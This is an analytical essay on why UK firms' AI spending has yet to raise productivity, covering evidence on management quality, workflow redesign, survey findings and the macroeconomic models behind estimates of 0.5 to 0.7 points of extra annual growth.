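In the first year or two, wasted spending on AI looks the same as spending that has yet to pay off, so no single survey can distinguish them. Comparing firms that have used AI for the same length of time would help. If firms that adopted it in 2023 had gained no more by their third year than by their first, it would be hard to attribute low returns to a delay.

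The Decision Maker Panel already collects much of the data needed to compare firms' AI spending with their returns. It asks the same firms about sales, prices, wages, employment and capital spending, and researchers can match the answers to company accounts. A yearly question on AI spending, including subscriptions and staff training, would supply most of what is missing. Firms that choose to spend heavily on AI would still differ from those that do not, and may have been growing faster anyway. The government could address this problem by offering training vouchers to randomly selected firms, because any later difference in sales per employee between firms with and without an offer would be due to the vouchers or to chance.

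## Studies of management and the redesign of work

The Productivity Institute blames the AI ambition gap on management, not technology. It wants business leaders to set a clear strategic direction, create incentives for change, and give staff the skills and confidence to try things safely. Above all, it wants them to redesign whole workflows, so that time saved on one task improves the final result. UK data show that better-managed firms were somewhat more likely to take up AI. Whether better management or redesigned work makes AI pay is much less certain, because most of the evidence comes from surveys that cannot separate the effect of redesign from other differences between companies that attempt it and those that don't.

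### Better-managed firms and the decision to use AI

Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than just plug and play*, used the Management and Expectations Survey, which the ONS runs every three years. The 2023 round went to more than 53,000 businesses with ten or more employees, and 27% replied. The survey excluded agriculture, financial services and the public sector. The economists matched the replies to the 2020 round to compare a firm's management in 2020 with its use of AI in 2023. ChatGPT did not exist in 2020, so it cannot have changed how a firm's managers worked then.

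The management score is the average of a firm's answers to 16 multiple-choice questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Firms score highly if they review their processes regularly, track their performance, set clear targets, train their staff and promote on merit. The average score in 2020 was 0.59.

Half of the 7,525 matched firms said AI was not applicable to their business, and only 8.6% used it. The main comparison is between firms that used AI and firms that considered it applicable but had not tried it. After dropping incomplete answers, the economists had 1,292 firms, about a third of which used AI. Their equation amounts to this:

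chance of using AI in 2023 = β × management score in 2020 + effects of productivity, size, industry, age and region + unexplained remainder

They estimated β at 0.263, so a firm with a score 0.1 higher was 2.6 percentage points more likely to use AI. In September 2026 they presented a slightly higher estimate of 0.275 at the institute's conference, in slides titled *More than Just Plug & Play*.

The effect is fairly small. Scores have a standard deviation of 0.16, so going from an average firm to a clearly better-managed one raises the chance of using AI from about 32% to 36%. The equation explains only about 2% of the variation in which firms used AI. That share is usually low when the outcome is yes or no, but factors other than management could still matter a great deal.

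The economists also tested the four parts of the score separately:

| Part of the score | What the questions cover | Rise in the chance of using AI for each extra 0.1 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance indicators | How many measures the firm tracks and how often it reviews them | 2.2 points | At the 10% level |
| Targets | How the firm sets targets, tells staff about them and rewards success | 1.7 points | At the 1% level |
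| Continuous improvement | Whether the firm fixes problems only as they arise or improves its processes systematically | 1.0 point | No |
| Employment practices | Promotion, training and dealing with poor performance | 0.8 points | No |

These results fit some of the institute's advice better than the rest. Clear direction and incentives resemble the questions about targets, which have the most reliable link with AI use. Training falls under employment practices, and workflow redesign is closest to continuous improvement. Neither of those categories has a clear link with AI use, but the estimates are imprecise, and the true effect of continuous improvement could be as large as that of targets. The results give reason to doubt that every kind of good management helps equally, but they do not show that training is useless.

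Coyle and colleagues then ran the same test on other technologies. Management scores did not predict whether a firm used robots, specialised software or specialised equipment. They did predict the use of cloud computing, but the effect was less than half as large as for AI. The economists suggest that AI needs more management because its output varies, and people have to interpret that output and keep checking that the AI works.

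They also consider a simpler explanation, that AI was new in 2023 and good managers try new things sooner. About 75% of the matched firms already used cloud computing and 70% used specialised software, which left little for management to explain. Widespread use cannot explain the result for robots, since only 8.5% of firms used them, almost the same share as used AI. But robots are much older, and a firm that still had none in 2023 may not have had enough repetitive physical work to justify one.

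Firms with several sites were 5.6 percentage points less likely to use AI if they made all decisions about new products at headquarters than if they let individual sites decide. Centralising decisions about hiring or investment made no clear difference. People close to the work may be better at spotting where AI would help, although the economists offer this explanation tentatively. A franchise, for example, may let its branches decide on both new products and new technology without one causing the other.

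### From a trial to regular use

Coyle and colleagues say they document which firms adopt AI, not how effectively firms use it. They mention that productivity and employment later grew faster at firms that adopted AI, but well-managed firms might have grown faster anyway.

One of their supplementary tests is more relevant to the institute's complaint that fewer than half of organisations have got beyond pilot projects. It compares firms that were using AI with firms that had tested it but were not using it. Better-managed firms were no more likely to be users, and the estimate is slightly negative and statistically insignificant. When the economists grouped users with testers and compared them with firms that had done neither, the link with management was stronger than in the main result. Good management seems to have helped firms start a trial, with no visible effect on whether the trial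 led to regular use.

I would not put much weight on this, because the comparison covers only 849 firms and could have missed a modest benefit. Some of the firms still testing AI at the end of 2023 had also had little time to do anything else. A good manager may also test a tool, find that it isn't worth the money and drop it, which would count as a failure in a survey that treats every pilot as an unfinished rollout.

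### Why AI might need other investment

The institute's diagnosis draws on research about earlier computers. As Coyle and colleagues summarise it, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) found that firms became more productive only if they invested in information technology, organisation and workers' skills together. Economists call such investments complements, because each is worth more when the firm also has the others. For AI and redesign, the size of this effect is:

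extra gain from combining them = gain from both − gain from AI alone − gain from redesign alone

Suppose an insurer passes each claim through four people. If AI drafts the letters and nothing else changes, the department settles 2% more claims an hour. If instead one person handles each simple claim from start to finish, without AI, the department settles 3% more. If the department makes both changes, it settles 10% more, because AI can answer questions that that person would otherwise have to send to a specialist. The extra gain from combining the two changes is 10 − 2 − 3 = 5 percentage points.

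The institute's argument depends on those 5 points. Without them, redesigning the claims process might still be a good idea, but it would have little to do with AI, and the insurer could have done it years ago. A firm that installs AI and reorganises at the same time can't tell how much of its 10% gain came from each.

Redesign and training are intangible investments. Like a machine, they cost money now and bring benefits for years, but most official statistics treat them as running costs. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) used this mismatch to explain the J-curve, in which measured productivity dips and later rises.

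For example, a firm might have ten workers who each produce £100,000 of goods a year. In the first year of its AI project, it moves one of them from production to redesigning the work. The next year that worker returns to production, and the new process lets all ten produce 5% more.

| | Workers in production | Output | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the project | 10 | £1,000,000 | £100,000 |
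| Year of redesign | 9 | £900,000 | £90,000 |
| Following year | 10 | £1,050,000 | £105,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 16.7%, although workers did not put in less effort in the first year or become a sixth better at their jobs in the second. If statisticians counted the new process as part of the firm's output, and valued it at the £100,000 of output the firm gave up, output per worker in the year of redesign would stay at £100,000 instead of falling.

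Later the error reverses, and economists overstate total factor productivity (TFP). The new process helps to produce the extra £50,000, but the firm's measured capital does not include it, so economists credit the whole gain to TFP, although part of the gain is a return on the earlier investment. The firm needs two years of the extra £50,000 to recover its £100,000, so it loses money if it has to replace the process after one year.

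The example also shows that a J-curve can mislead. If the redesign had achieved nothing, the tenth worker would still have gone back to production, and measured output per worker would have risen by 11%, from £90,000 to £100,000. A recovery after a dip is evidence of a successful investment only if productivity ends up higher than it would have been without the project.

The missing investment can be large across a whole economy. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) cites an estimate by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson that TFP was 15.9% higher than the official figure by 2017, once they adjusted for intangibles that the statistics had missed. That gap is in the level of productivity and built up over many years, so it is not a difference in annual growth. The estimate also predates the AI tools that firms are buying now, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect for those tools.

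### Recent tests of the J-curve

Records from the U.S. Census Bureau provide some support. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), American firms that adopted industrial AI early had production disruptions at first, but most improved in the medium term. Because some did not recover, a fall in productivity is not a reliable sign of a later gain. The paper nevertheless places AI-assisted software development at the bottom of a J-curve, on the grounds that firms have bought the tools before learning to specify and check the work. That fits the bottlenecks in code review, but it will take a few years to find out whether it is correct.

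*The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of American banks, claims a clearer result. It dates each bank's adoption of generative AI to the quarter when the bank first mentioned the technology in its regulatory filings. Adopters' return on assets fell relative to that of other banks in the quarters before the first mention. It then rose from about 0.10 percentage points below the comparison to 0.30 points above it in the quarter of the mention. The study interprets the fall as the cost of preparing for AI and the rise as the reward.

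The timing makes this hard to believe. For a bank with $10 billion of assets, a rise of 0.40 percentage points is worth $40 million, and a new tool would be unlikely to bring in that much in the quarter when the bank first wrote about it. Executives may be more eager to talk about AI when results have improved for some other reason, such as a change in interest rates. The comparison also works best if adopters and other banks follow the same trend until adoption, as the developers in the GitHub study did, but the fall beforehand shows that these banks did not. In addition, return on assets measures profit rather than productivity.

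*AI Spillover is Different* (2025) reviews the earlier research and concludes that gains from AI depend heavily on how far a firm reorganises. Most economists in this field broadly agree, though the empirical evidence for generative AI is still much weaker than the theory.

### What managers and chief executives report

The Chartered Management Institute (CMI) surveyed more than 1,000 UK managers and reached much the same conclusion as The Productivity Institute. In its *UK firms embrace AI boom, but bosses lack training to deliver it* (2026), 68% of organisations were still testing AI or running early pilots, yet 52% of managers expected their organisation to be "AI future-ready" within a year. Only 12% felt very confident about managing teams that use AI, and 10% about managing teams that use AI agents. While 64% of managers said senior leaders encouraged experiments with AI, only 13% strongly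 agreed that those leaders actively used it themselves. CMI (2026) calls this kind of mismatch a "say-do gap" in the foreword to the full report.

These answers show that many managers feel unprepared, but not that preparing them would raise productivity, because CMI does not compare the results of confident and unconfident managers. Even a large difference would be hard to interpret, since a successful AI project can itself make a manager confident. CMI also has a commercial interest in the finding, as it launched qualifications in leadership for AI in April 2026, two months before it announced that bosses lacked training.

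Chief executives also blame their organisations more often than the technology. BCG's *CEOs Are Starting to See Value from AI* draws on a survey of 152 of them. The most common obstacle, mentioned by 56%, was an unclear link between AI projects and financial results. BCG counts this as a problem of execution. The link may be unclear because nobody set a goal or measured the outcome, but it will also be unclear if the project makes no profit.

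The CBI reports that returns on AI met or beat expectations at 49% of "deployment leaders" and 15% of "laggards". These figures come from a survey of 415 chief executives that the consultancy Oliver Wyman ran with the New York Stock Exchange in early 2026. In *The CEO Agenda 2026*, Kreacic, Romeo and colleagues (2026) define a deployment leader as a company that uses AI at scale for at least two purposes, such as customer service and forecasting. (Oliver Wyman's press release for the survey, *CEOs Convert Disruption Into Competitive Advantage* (2026), gives 17% for laggards instead of 15%.) Among leaders, 49% were redesigning workflows, compared with 32% of companies stuck in pilots. Kreacic and colleagues conclude that "Deployment drives ROI" (return on investment).

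Much of the gap could come from companies that do not know their returns yet. Across the whole survey, 53% of chief executives said it was too early to judge, and this is presumably far more common at companies that are only running pilots. About 35% of the companies were leaders. If 20% of leaders and 70% of laggards had said it was too early, the average would be close to the survey's 53%. Then:

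- Leaders who could judge and were satisfied: 49 ÷ 80 = 61%
- Laggards who could judge and were satisfied: 15 ÷ 30 = 50%

On these assumptions, the gap shrinks from 34 percentage points to 11. The split between leaders and laggards is invented, but the published figures do not rule it out.

Company size could explain much of the difference in redesign. Among companies with more than $5 billion in revenue, 49% were making the redesign of roles and workflows a priority, the same share as among deployment leaders. Large companies were also about twice as likely as small ones to use AI at scale in operations and customer service. They may prioritize redesign and use AI at scale simply because they have the money and staff. The question about redesign also seems to have been about current priorities, and redesign cannot explain the existing returns of a company that has only just made it a priority.

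The survey is a poor guide to British firms. More than half of the chief executives were in North America and 132 were in Europe, with no separate figures for the UK.

### Whether redesign causes the gains

Well-run firms may be more likely both to redesign their work and to profit from AI, even if the redesign doesn't add to their profits. In the following invented group of 100 firms, 60% of well-run firms and 20% of badly run ones profit from AI, whether or not they redesign their work. The well-run firms are much more likely to redesign it.

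| | Redesigned work | Did not redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run firms that profit from AI | 24 of 40 | 6 of 10 |
| Badly run firms that profit from AI | 2 of 10 | 8 of 40 |
| All firms that profit from AI | 26 of 50 (52%) | 14 of 50 (28%) |

In this example, redesigning work has no effect on a firm's chance of profiting from AI, but somebody who saw only the bottom row would conclude that it nearly doubles that chance.

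Economists can reduce this problem by comparing firms with similar management. The ONS already has most of the data. Coyle and colleagues linked the management survey to official records of firms' sales, wages and spending. In a future round, the ONS could ask firms that use AI whether they had redesigned any work, then use those records to track their output per worker. If firms that had redesigned their work became more productive than others with the same management score, the case for redesign would be much stronger. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because a score from 16 questions cannot capture everything that makes a firm well run.

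There is also reason to think that some redesign is worthwhile. A bottleneck in code review, for example, holds up work even at a well-managed company. The software company that set out to double its output probably comes closest to a natural experiment in changing the workflow, because it gave much of its code review to AI tools. But review changed gradually, while engineers were also using AI more heavily to write code, so the company's records can't be used to separate the effect of the new process from the effect of the tools.

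The trials at the American support desk, at METR and in UK government departments gave people an AI tool and largely left the surrounding process alone. To test the institute's advice, an organisation with many similar branches could assign each one at random to AI alone, redesign alone, both or neither. The most important result would be the extra gain from combining AI and redesign, which was 5 percentage points in the insurer's case.

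That extra gain is difficult to measure because it depends on the averages of all four groups, each with its own margin of error. If output per hour typically varies by 10% between branches, and each group has 125 of them, the standard error is:

2 × 10 ÷ √125 = 1.8 percentage points

This would give the trial about an 80% chance of detecting a true extra gain of 5 points. It would need 500 branches, which rules out nearly all firms. Comparing each branch with its own earlier record would reduce that number. A large retailer or a government department with hundreds of local offices could run such a trial. A smaller organisation could introduce the new process in a few offices at a time, in random order, and compare them with the offices still waiting. The support desk's slow rollout worked in much the same way, except that managers chose who went first.

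### What the institute and business groups ask for

The CBI's *The adoption decade*, a joint report with Oliver Wyman, sets out the fullest programme for the UK. It recommends that firms choose a few valuable uses of AI, take them beyond the pilot stage, train people for their roles, and judge success by business results rather than the number of tools in use. Its best practices also include leadership from the top, redesigned workflows, sound data and clear rules for using AI. Under its recommendations, headquarters would control security and standards, while local teams would find uses and redesign their own processes. This division is consistent with Coyle and colleagues' findings on product development.

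The list comes from interviews, existing research and a taskforce of large companies, including BT, Lloyds Banking Group and Accenture. Firms that are doing well with AI are a sensible source of ideas, but studying them cannot show how many others followed the same advice and failed. The CBI and the institute may also give managers conflicting advice, since the institute wants staff to feel free to experiment and the CBI wants firms to move away from "ad hoc experimentation". A firm could follow both by letting anyone try a tool and ending trials that have shown no benefit by an agreed date.

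The CBI wants the government to use more AI in public services, make regulators easier to access, provide regional support for firms, and improve data, energy supply and mobile coverage. It also wants a national system for measuring how deeply firms use AI and what they gain from it, and a delivery group that it would convene. In a separate report on skills, the CBI argues for sustained public support for AI literacy among all workers. The British Chambers of Commerce wants help for smaller firms with the financial, technical and staffing barriers to AI, according to Business Quarter's *British businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026).

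Coyle and colleagues would target support more narrowly. They think training in performance measures and targets may do more for AI adoption than general management courses, and that subsidies suit robots better than AI. Their results provide some evidence for this, but the estimated effect is small, and firms that learn to set targets on a government course may not behave like firms that already set them in 2020. The results also don't show that the extra adoption would raise productivity.

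The CBI's proposal for better measurement has the strongest case, because it would be useful whether or not redesign works. On present evidence, national public funding for redesign is harder to justify. A reasonable first step would be a small trial that offers help with redesign to randomly chosen firms.

The institute's advice is sensible for an individual firm. Setting a target and recording how long the work takes now are cheap, and the records would be useful even if the AI proved disappointing. Reorganising a whole company, however, is expensive and hard to reverse, so a firm could first try the new process in half of its teams for a few months and see whether they get more done than the other half.

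## Economic models and the 0.5 to 0.7 point estimate

Whether the UK should help firms redesign their work depends partly on how much the country would gain. The Productivity Institute estimated this gain at 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a year, but announced the figure without giving a method or time period. It is unclear whether the researchers built their own model or took the range from published work.

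The range of 0.5 to 0.7 points is close to several published estimates of everything AI would add to UK labour productivity growth over ten years. It is a reasonable estimate of that total, but it looks high as an estimate of what better management would add on top of the gains firms will make anyway.

Over ten years, the institute's range compounds to 5.1% to 7.2%, so a firm that would otherwise produce £60 an hour by then would produce about £63 or £64. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), cites estimates of AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP) that range from below 1% to 35% over a decade.

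Most of these models estimate a one-off rise in the level of productivity, which economists spread over ten years to get a yearly figure. Once firms have finished adopting AI, the extra growth ends. If the institute's figure is of this kind, productivity would still be only 5% to 7% higher after 30 years, compared with 16% to 23% if the extra growth were permanent.

### How economists get from tasks to the whole economy

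The usual method comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It multiplies three numbers:

rise in TFP = share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth giving to AI × cost saving on each

A task is exposed if AI could do it or make it much quicker. It is worth giving to AI only if the AI costs less than the labour it saves, which rules out many tasks that AI could technically do.

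Acemoglu uses a labour cost saving of 27%, an average from experiments that include the customer-support and writing studies. Labour makes up about 57% of the cost of AI-exposed work in his calculation, so the total cost of a task falls by about 15% (0.27 × 0.57).

*Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) puts Acemoglu's estimate at only 0.1 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year over the next decade. That figure implies that AI would take on only about 4% of the economy's tasks.

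For example, suppose firms spend £100 on production, and £20 of that goes on tasks exposed to AI. A fifth of those tasks, costing £4, are worth giving to AI, which does them for 15% less. This saves 60p, so TFP rises by 0.6% over ten years. The £20 and the fifth are invented, but any two shares that multiply to 4% give the same answer.

Labour productivity rises by more than TFP, because firms invest more when each machine or program earns more. If hours stay the same and capital grows as fast as output, the formula for TFP growth rearranges to:

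growth in labour productivity = growth in TFP ÷ labour's share of income

Economists usually put labour's share at about two-thirds, which makes the rise in labour productivity 1.5 times the rise in TFP. BCG's *AI Productivity Model Methodology Note* uses Acemoglu's share of 0.57 instead, which makes it 1.75 times. Acemoglu's 0.6% rise in TFP then becomes a rise of about 1% in labour productivity, or 0.1 points a year. Using 0.57 rather than two-thirds raises BCG's estimates of labour productivity gains by about a sixth.

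If the institute's range referred to TFP, labour productivity would grow by an extra 0.75 to 1.05 points a year, using the usual multiple.

### How the OECD reaches several tenths of a point

Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD adapted Acemoglu's method to the G7 group of large advanced economies. They estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to UK labour productivity growth over ten years. They get the low figure by assuming that AI spreads as slowly as electricity did and can do only what language models could do in 2023. They get the high figure by assuming that it spreads as fast as mobile phones did and that firms have more capable software built on those models.

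The result is so much higher than Acemoglu's partly because it assumes a larger saving on each task. Filippucci and colleagues use 30%, the average of the three most precisely estimated effects in the experiments. That is close to Acemoglu's 27%, but they apply it to the whole cost of the task instead of labour alone. They argue that someone who finishes sooner also uses a computer and a desk for less time.

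The other reason is that AI reaches more work. The OECD economists use a forecast of the share of firms that will use AI in their core business, instead of the share of tasks worth giving to AI. For the UK, the forecast is 30% to about 60% by 2034. They count 50% to 80% of tasks in finance, IT and professional services as exposed to AI, compared with about 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction.

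The five industries most exposed to AI make up about 23% of the UK economy. Suppose AI could help with 65% of the tasks in those industries and 33% of the tasks elsewhere. It could then help with about 40% of tasks across the economy (0.23 × 65% + 0.77 × 33%). If the share of firms using AI in their core business rose from 10% to 45%, AI would be used for another 14% of the economy's tasks (40% × 35 percentage points). The table compares this example with Acemoglu's result.

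| | Acemoglu | Example with OECD-style inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI takes on | 4% | 14% |
| Saving on each task | 15% | 30% |
| Rise in TFP over ten years | 0.6% | 4.2% |
| Rise in labour productivity over ten years | 1% | 6.3% |
| Extra labour productivity growth a year | 0.1 points | 0.6 points |

The example falls in the middle of the institute's range without any extreme assumption. With the OECD's 30% saving and the usual multiple, a gain of 0.5 to 0.7 points requires AI to take on another 11% to 16% of the economy's work within ten years. The institute says most workers now use AI for no more than one to two hours a week, or 2.5% to 5% of a 40-hour week, so AI would have to be used for several times as much work as it is today.

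The share of UK firms using AI is the least reliable of the OECD's inputs. British data on core business use were not comparable with other countries', so Filippucci and colleagues estimated the share from the UK's digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries. That estimate probably affects the result more than the mix of industries does. In Japan and Italy, the most exposed industries make up about 15% of the economy. Replacing 23% with 15% in the example lowers average exposure only from 40% to 38%, yet the OECD's estimates for those two countries are 0.2 to 0.8 points, around half to two-thirds of the UK's. Much of the remaining difference must come from how many firms the economists expect to use AI.

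An earlier OECD paper on the United States, *Miracle or Myth* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), gives main estimates of 0.4 to 0.9 points a year for labour productivity and 0.25 to 0.6 for TFP. The institute's range fits inside the labour productivity range but not the TFP range, which is another reason to think it refers to labour productivity.

### What "closing the gap" assumes

The gain from closing the gap is the difference between two productivity forecasts, one in which firms use AI as well as they could and one in which they carry on as they are. The OECD's estimate of 0.4 to 1.3 points instead compares growth with AI to growth without any further adoption.

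BCG's model of the UK comes closest to providing both forecasts. In its first scenario, all industries adopt off-the-shelf tools such as chatbots and writing assistants, which adds 0.3 points a year to labour productivity growth. In its second, six industries, including finance, IT and public administration, also adopt specialised tools and rebuild their workflows around them, which BCG calls "deep adoption". The total then rises to 0.7 points, or 0.8 if six more industries, including manufacturing and retail, do the same. Deep adoption resembles what the institute wants firms to do.

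The institute's estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 points is close to BCG's total for deep adoption. But if British firms are already on course for shallow adoption, the fairer comparison is with the gap between shallow and deep adoption, which is only 0.4 to 0.5 points. There is no sign that the institute used BCG's figures.

In BCG's model, most of the benefit of deep adoption comes from a few industries. BCG found strong evidence of a larger gain per worker only in IT, finance and professional services. For other industries, it assumes that specialised tools help each worker no more than off-the-shelf ones, though they can be used in more kinds of job. A hotel or a coach company that followed the institute's advice would therefore add little to the national figure.

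Some of BCG's other choices push its estimates up. Where a single study gave a range of results, BCG used the top of the range. It also assumed that the share of firms using AI would rise from 8% in 2026 to 76% in 2036, following a curve based on the spread of the internet. The 8% is the share using machine learning to process data. BCG chose it over the 35% using any AI because it wanted a measure of AI built into a firm's operations.

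That is a sensible starting point for deep adoption, but not for off-the-shelf tools, which many of the 35% already have. Starting from 35% would cut the increase from 68 points to 41 and BCG's estimate for these tools from 0.3 points a year to less than 0.2. The gap between shallow and deep adoption would then widen to 0.5 to 0.6 points. BCG's numbers can support at least the lower half of the institute's range, but only if firms left alone will gain very little.

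The IMF's model produces a smaller gap. In the model, firms compare the cost of AI with a worker's wage for each task, and Bellon and colleagues find that AI would raise UK output by about 8% over ten years. They also find that halving the uncertainty about what regulations allow would add 1.7 percentage points to that gain by the tenth year, and that training or recruiting enough AI specialists to halve the extra pay they earn would add 1.6. Together, the two policies would add 0.3 points a year.

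Bellon and colleagues say the two policies could jointly increase the output gain from AI by two-thirds. That matches their fifth-year figures, in which the separate effects add up to 63% of the original gain. By the tenth year, the combined increase would be only about 42%, unless each policy makes the other more effective. Neither policy is the same as better management, so the model doesn't test the institute's main advice. But it suggests that removing two large obstacles would add about half of what the institute expects from closing the gap.

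Closing the gap completely is also an extreme assumption, because every firm would have to use AI as well as it could, including those whose managers have never tried it. If firms closed half the gap in ten years, which would still be a big change, the gain would be 0.25 to 0.35 points a year.

### UK estimates on the same annual basis

The following figures are averages over ten years. They refer to labour productivity or output per worker unless the table says otherwise.

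| Estimate for the UK | Extra growth a year | Total after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Bellon and colleagues (IMF), TFP | 0.14 points | 1.4% |
| Learning and Work Institute | about 0.25 points | about 2.3% by 2035 |
| BCG, off-the-shelf tools | 0.3 points | 3.0% |
| Office for Budget Responsibility, upper figure | about 0.4 points, if the effect builds steadily | about 4.5% |
| The Productivity Institute | 0.5 to 0.7 points | 5.1% to 7.2% |
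| BCG, deep adoption | 0.7 to 0.8 points | 7.2% to 8.3% |
| Bellon and colleagues (IMF), output | 0.8 points | 8.0% |
| Filippucci and colleagues (OECD) | 0.4 to 1.3 points | 4.1% to 13.8% |
| UK government | up to 1.5 points | up to 16.1% |

The government attributed its figure to the IMF when it launched its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. The figure assumes that the UK fully embraces AI. The IMF's own model of the UK, published 18 months later, gives about half the gain in output and a tenth of the gain in total factor productivity (TFP).

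The two IMF rows come from the same model. The usual multiple would turn a TFP gain of 1.4% into a labour productivity gain of about 2%, but the model's gain is 8%. The rest comes from firms replacing labour with software, computers and data centres on a large scale. Bellon and colleagues assume that capital's share of national income will eventually rise by about 10 percentage points, as it did during the automation of routine work between 1980 and 2014, but in half the time. They also warn that the output figure may overstate what the UK earns, since firms will buy some of these services from abroad.

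The time period matters almost as much as the measure. An earlier IMF study by Misch and colleagues found a similar total gain in TFP for the UK, but over five years rather than the ten used by Bellon and colleagues. A total gain of 1.4% is 0.28 points a year over five years and 0.14 over ten.

The Learning and Work Institute, a UK research body, and the Rigby Foundation estimated that comprehensive training in AI skills could support a rise in productivity of around 2.3% by 2035 and add up to £80 billion to output, according to Business Quarter's *AI skills gap threatens £80bn productivity prize* (2026). This is one of the more relevant comparisons because training is a large part of what The Productivity Institute recommends. Averaged over the years to 2035, the rise is at most half of The Productivity Institute's lower figure.

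The £80 billion appears to be the extra output in 2035 alone, while BCG's headline figure of £1 trillion is the total extra output over the decade, so the two are probably not directly comparable.

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) makes the official forecasts behind the government's budgets. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reports that the OBR thought AI could lift productivity growth by as much as 0.8 percentage points within ten years. If the effect built up evenly, from 0.08 points in the first year to 0.8 in the tenth, it would average 0.44 points a year. The OBR considered the effect highly uncertain and expected most of it in the second half of the decade.

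BCG's adoption curve also puts most of the gain late in the ten-year period. By 2029, about 22% of firms would be using AI in their operations, and they would have produced only a fifth of the total gain. Even if the institute's estimate is right, productivity growth may barely increase in 2027 or 2028.

Figures of 1.5 points can also cover different periods. The news site teiss quotes the European Central Bank's Philip Lane as saying that AI could add at least 1.5 percentage points to productivity growth over ten years if it spreads like the internet. That is a total for the euro area and averages 0.15 points a year, a tenth of the UK government's figure of 1.5 points a year.

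### The comparison of six countries

The institute says that, among six countries, the UK has the highest share of workers whom AI is likely to help rather than replace. This claim probably comes from IMF research. A chart in the paper by Bellon and colleagues uses a 2023 study by Pizzinelli and colleagues to compare the UK with the United States, Brazil, Colombia, South Africa and India.

In that study, each occupation gets two scores. Exposure measures how much the abilities the job requires overlap with what AI can do, and complementarity measures how likely AI is to assist a person instead of taking over. The complementarity score depends on working conditions, such as responsibility for other people's safety and how serious a mistake would be, and on how much training the job needs. Professionals and managers tend to score high on both, so they count as workers whom AI will help. Clerical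 staff have high exposure but low complementarity, so they count as easier to replace.

Nearly two-thirds of UK workers are in occupations exposed to AI, and more than half of those, at least a third of all workers, are in occupations that AI is likely to help. That is a high share, but of the other five countries, only the United States has a similar economy, and the other four have many more people in farming and other manual work. Coming first in this group does not show that the UK is better placed than Germany, France or Japan.

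The scores describe the work people do, not whether their employers use AI or gain from it. They also depend on a judgment about which jobs society will want humans to keep. A hospital may require a doctor to approve every diagnosis, however good its AI is, which protects the doctor's job but limits the time the AI can save. Bellon and colleagues find that many occupations with the most to gain from AI, including managers, lawyers and healthcare staff, also face the most uncertainty about how regulations allow them to use it.

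For productivity, it may not matter much whether AI helps workers or replaces them. Suppose ten people produce £500,000 of output a year, or £50,000 each. If AI helps all ten produce 10% more, output per worker rises to £55,000. If it replaces one and the other nine still produce £500,000, output per worker rises to £55,556. The workers would greatly prefer the first outcome, and so would the country unless the tenth person found other work, but productivity is almost the same. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the risk to jobs than about the size of the AI ambition gap.

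### Why the estimate could be too high

All these estimates rely on people using the time they save. BCG counts time saved one for one as a gain in TFP, assuming that workers spend it productively in the same job. It says this is standard in such research. The single-task trials did not test that assumption, and the Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that it held when its own staff used Copilot.

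McKinsey gives examples of how the savings can disappear. Members of a small customer-service team may each save a few hours, but not enough for the team to manage with one person fewer. A finance department may still have a person check every step, even where a mistake would do little harm. A firm that becomes much better than its rivals may still win customers slowly, because switching supplier is a nuisance. If industries that use AI well need fewer people, the workers may move to jobs such as care work, where productivity grows slowly. BCG's model leaves out this last effect because it keeps each industry's share of the economy fixed.

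Software companies give a rough idea of how large such losses could be. In the records from 718 firms, engineers wrote 30% more code after their firms adopted AI agents, but completed at most 12% more tasks. If all work kept the same share of its task savings, a model that gave 0.5 to 0.7 points before losses would give 0.2 to 0.3 at most. Software may lose more than other work because of its long chain of reviews. The institute may also have already allowed for some losses, which can't be checked without its method.

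The price of AI is a further risk, particularly for a country that buys most of it from abroad. In the IMF's model, Bellon and colleagues assume that prices will keep falling quickly. When they add a 25% surcharge on foreign AI, the gain in UK output after five years drops from 3.3% to 0.5%, because many tasks are no longer worth giving to AI. A British alternative that was 90% as effective would recover about half the loss. In their main forecast, they also assume that the government will have dealt with slow planning decisions, expensive energy and a shortage of finance for growing companies.

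### Why the estimate could be too low

The evidence behind these models is mostly about assistants that help a person with one task. The OECD's exposure ratings are based on what language models could do in 2023, and even its "expanded" version adds only software built on top of them. BCG assumes that AI will not improve after 2026. It also says its figures for software may look modest because firms have yet to realise the gains from rapid advances since the start of 2026.

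AI agents that carry out a whole process could change both the number of tasks AI takes on and the saving on each. McKinsey describes a call centre where AI that assisted staff cut the time to resolve a case by 5% to 10%. When the company redesigned the process around autonomous agents, the time fell by 60% to 90%, and the agents resolved 80% of basic problems without a person. McKinsey offers this as an illustration and sells this kind of redesign, so it is weak evidence of what a typical firm could achieve. But in the example with OECD-style inputs, raising the saving per task from 30% to 60% would double the gain in TFP and bring extra labour productivity growth to about 1.2 points a year.

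A saving that large would also make more tasks worth giving to AI, but the time people spend checking the results would reduce the benefit. The models do not account for checking time separately, which is a serious omission for AI agents.

AI could have a larger effect still if it sped up research, which the task-based formula doesn't account for. Faster discovery of new drugs, materials or software could raise productivity year after year, whereas a cheaper way to write reports raises it only once. Lane makes the same distinction and says AI would have its greatest impact if it increased the pace of innovation, because that could raise the long-run growth rate.

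Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, treat AI both as a technology that firms use and as a new way of inventing things. They base their forecast on recent investment in software, research and other intangibles. According to a summary from MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute that hosted a talk on the paper, their central estimate is that AI will add up to 1 point a year to US labour productivity growth.

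The same summary reports that software and software research accounted for half of American productivity growth between 2017 and 2024, or about 1 point a year. That figure covers all software, and most of the period came before ChatGPT, so it does not measure what recent AI has added.

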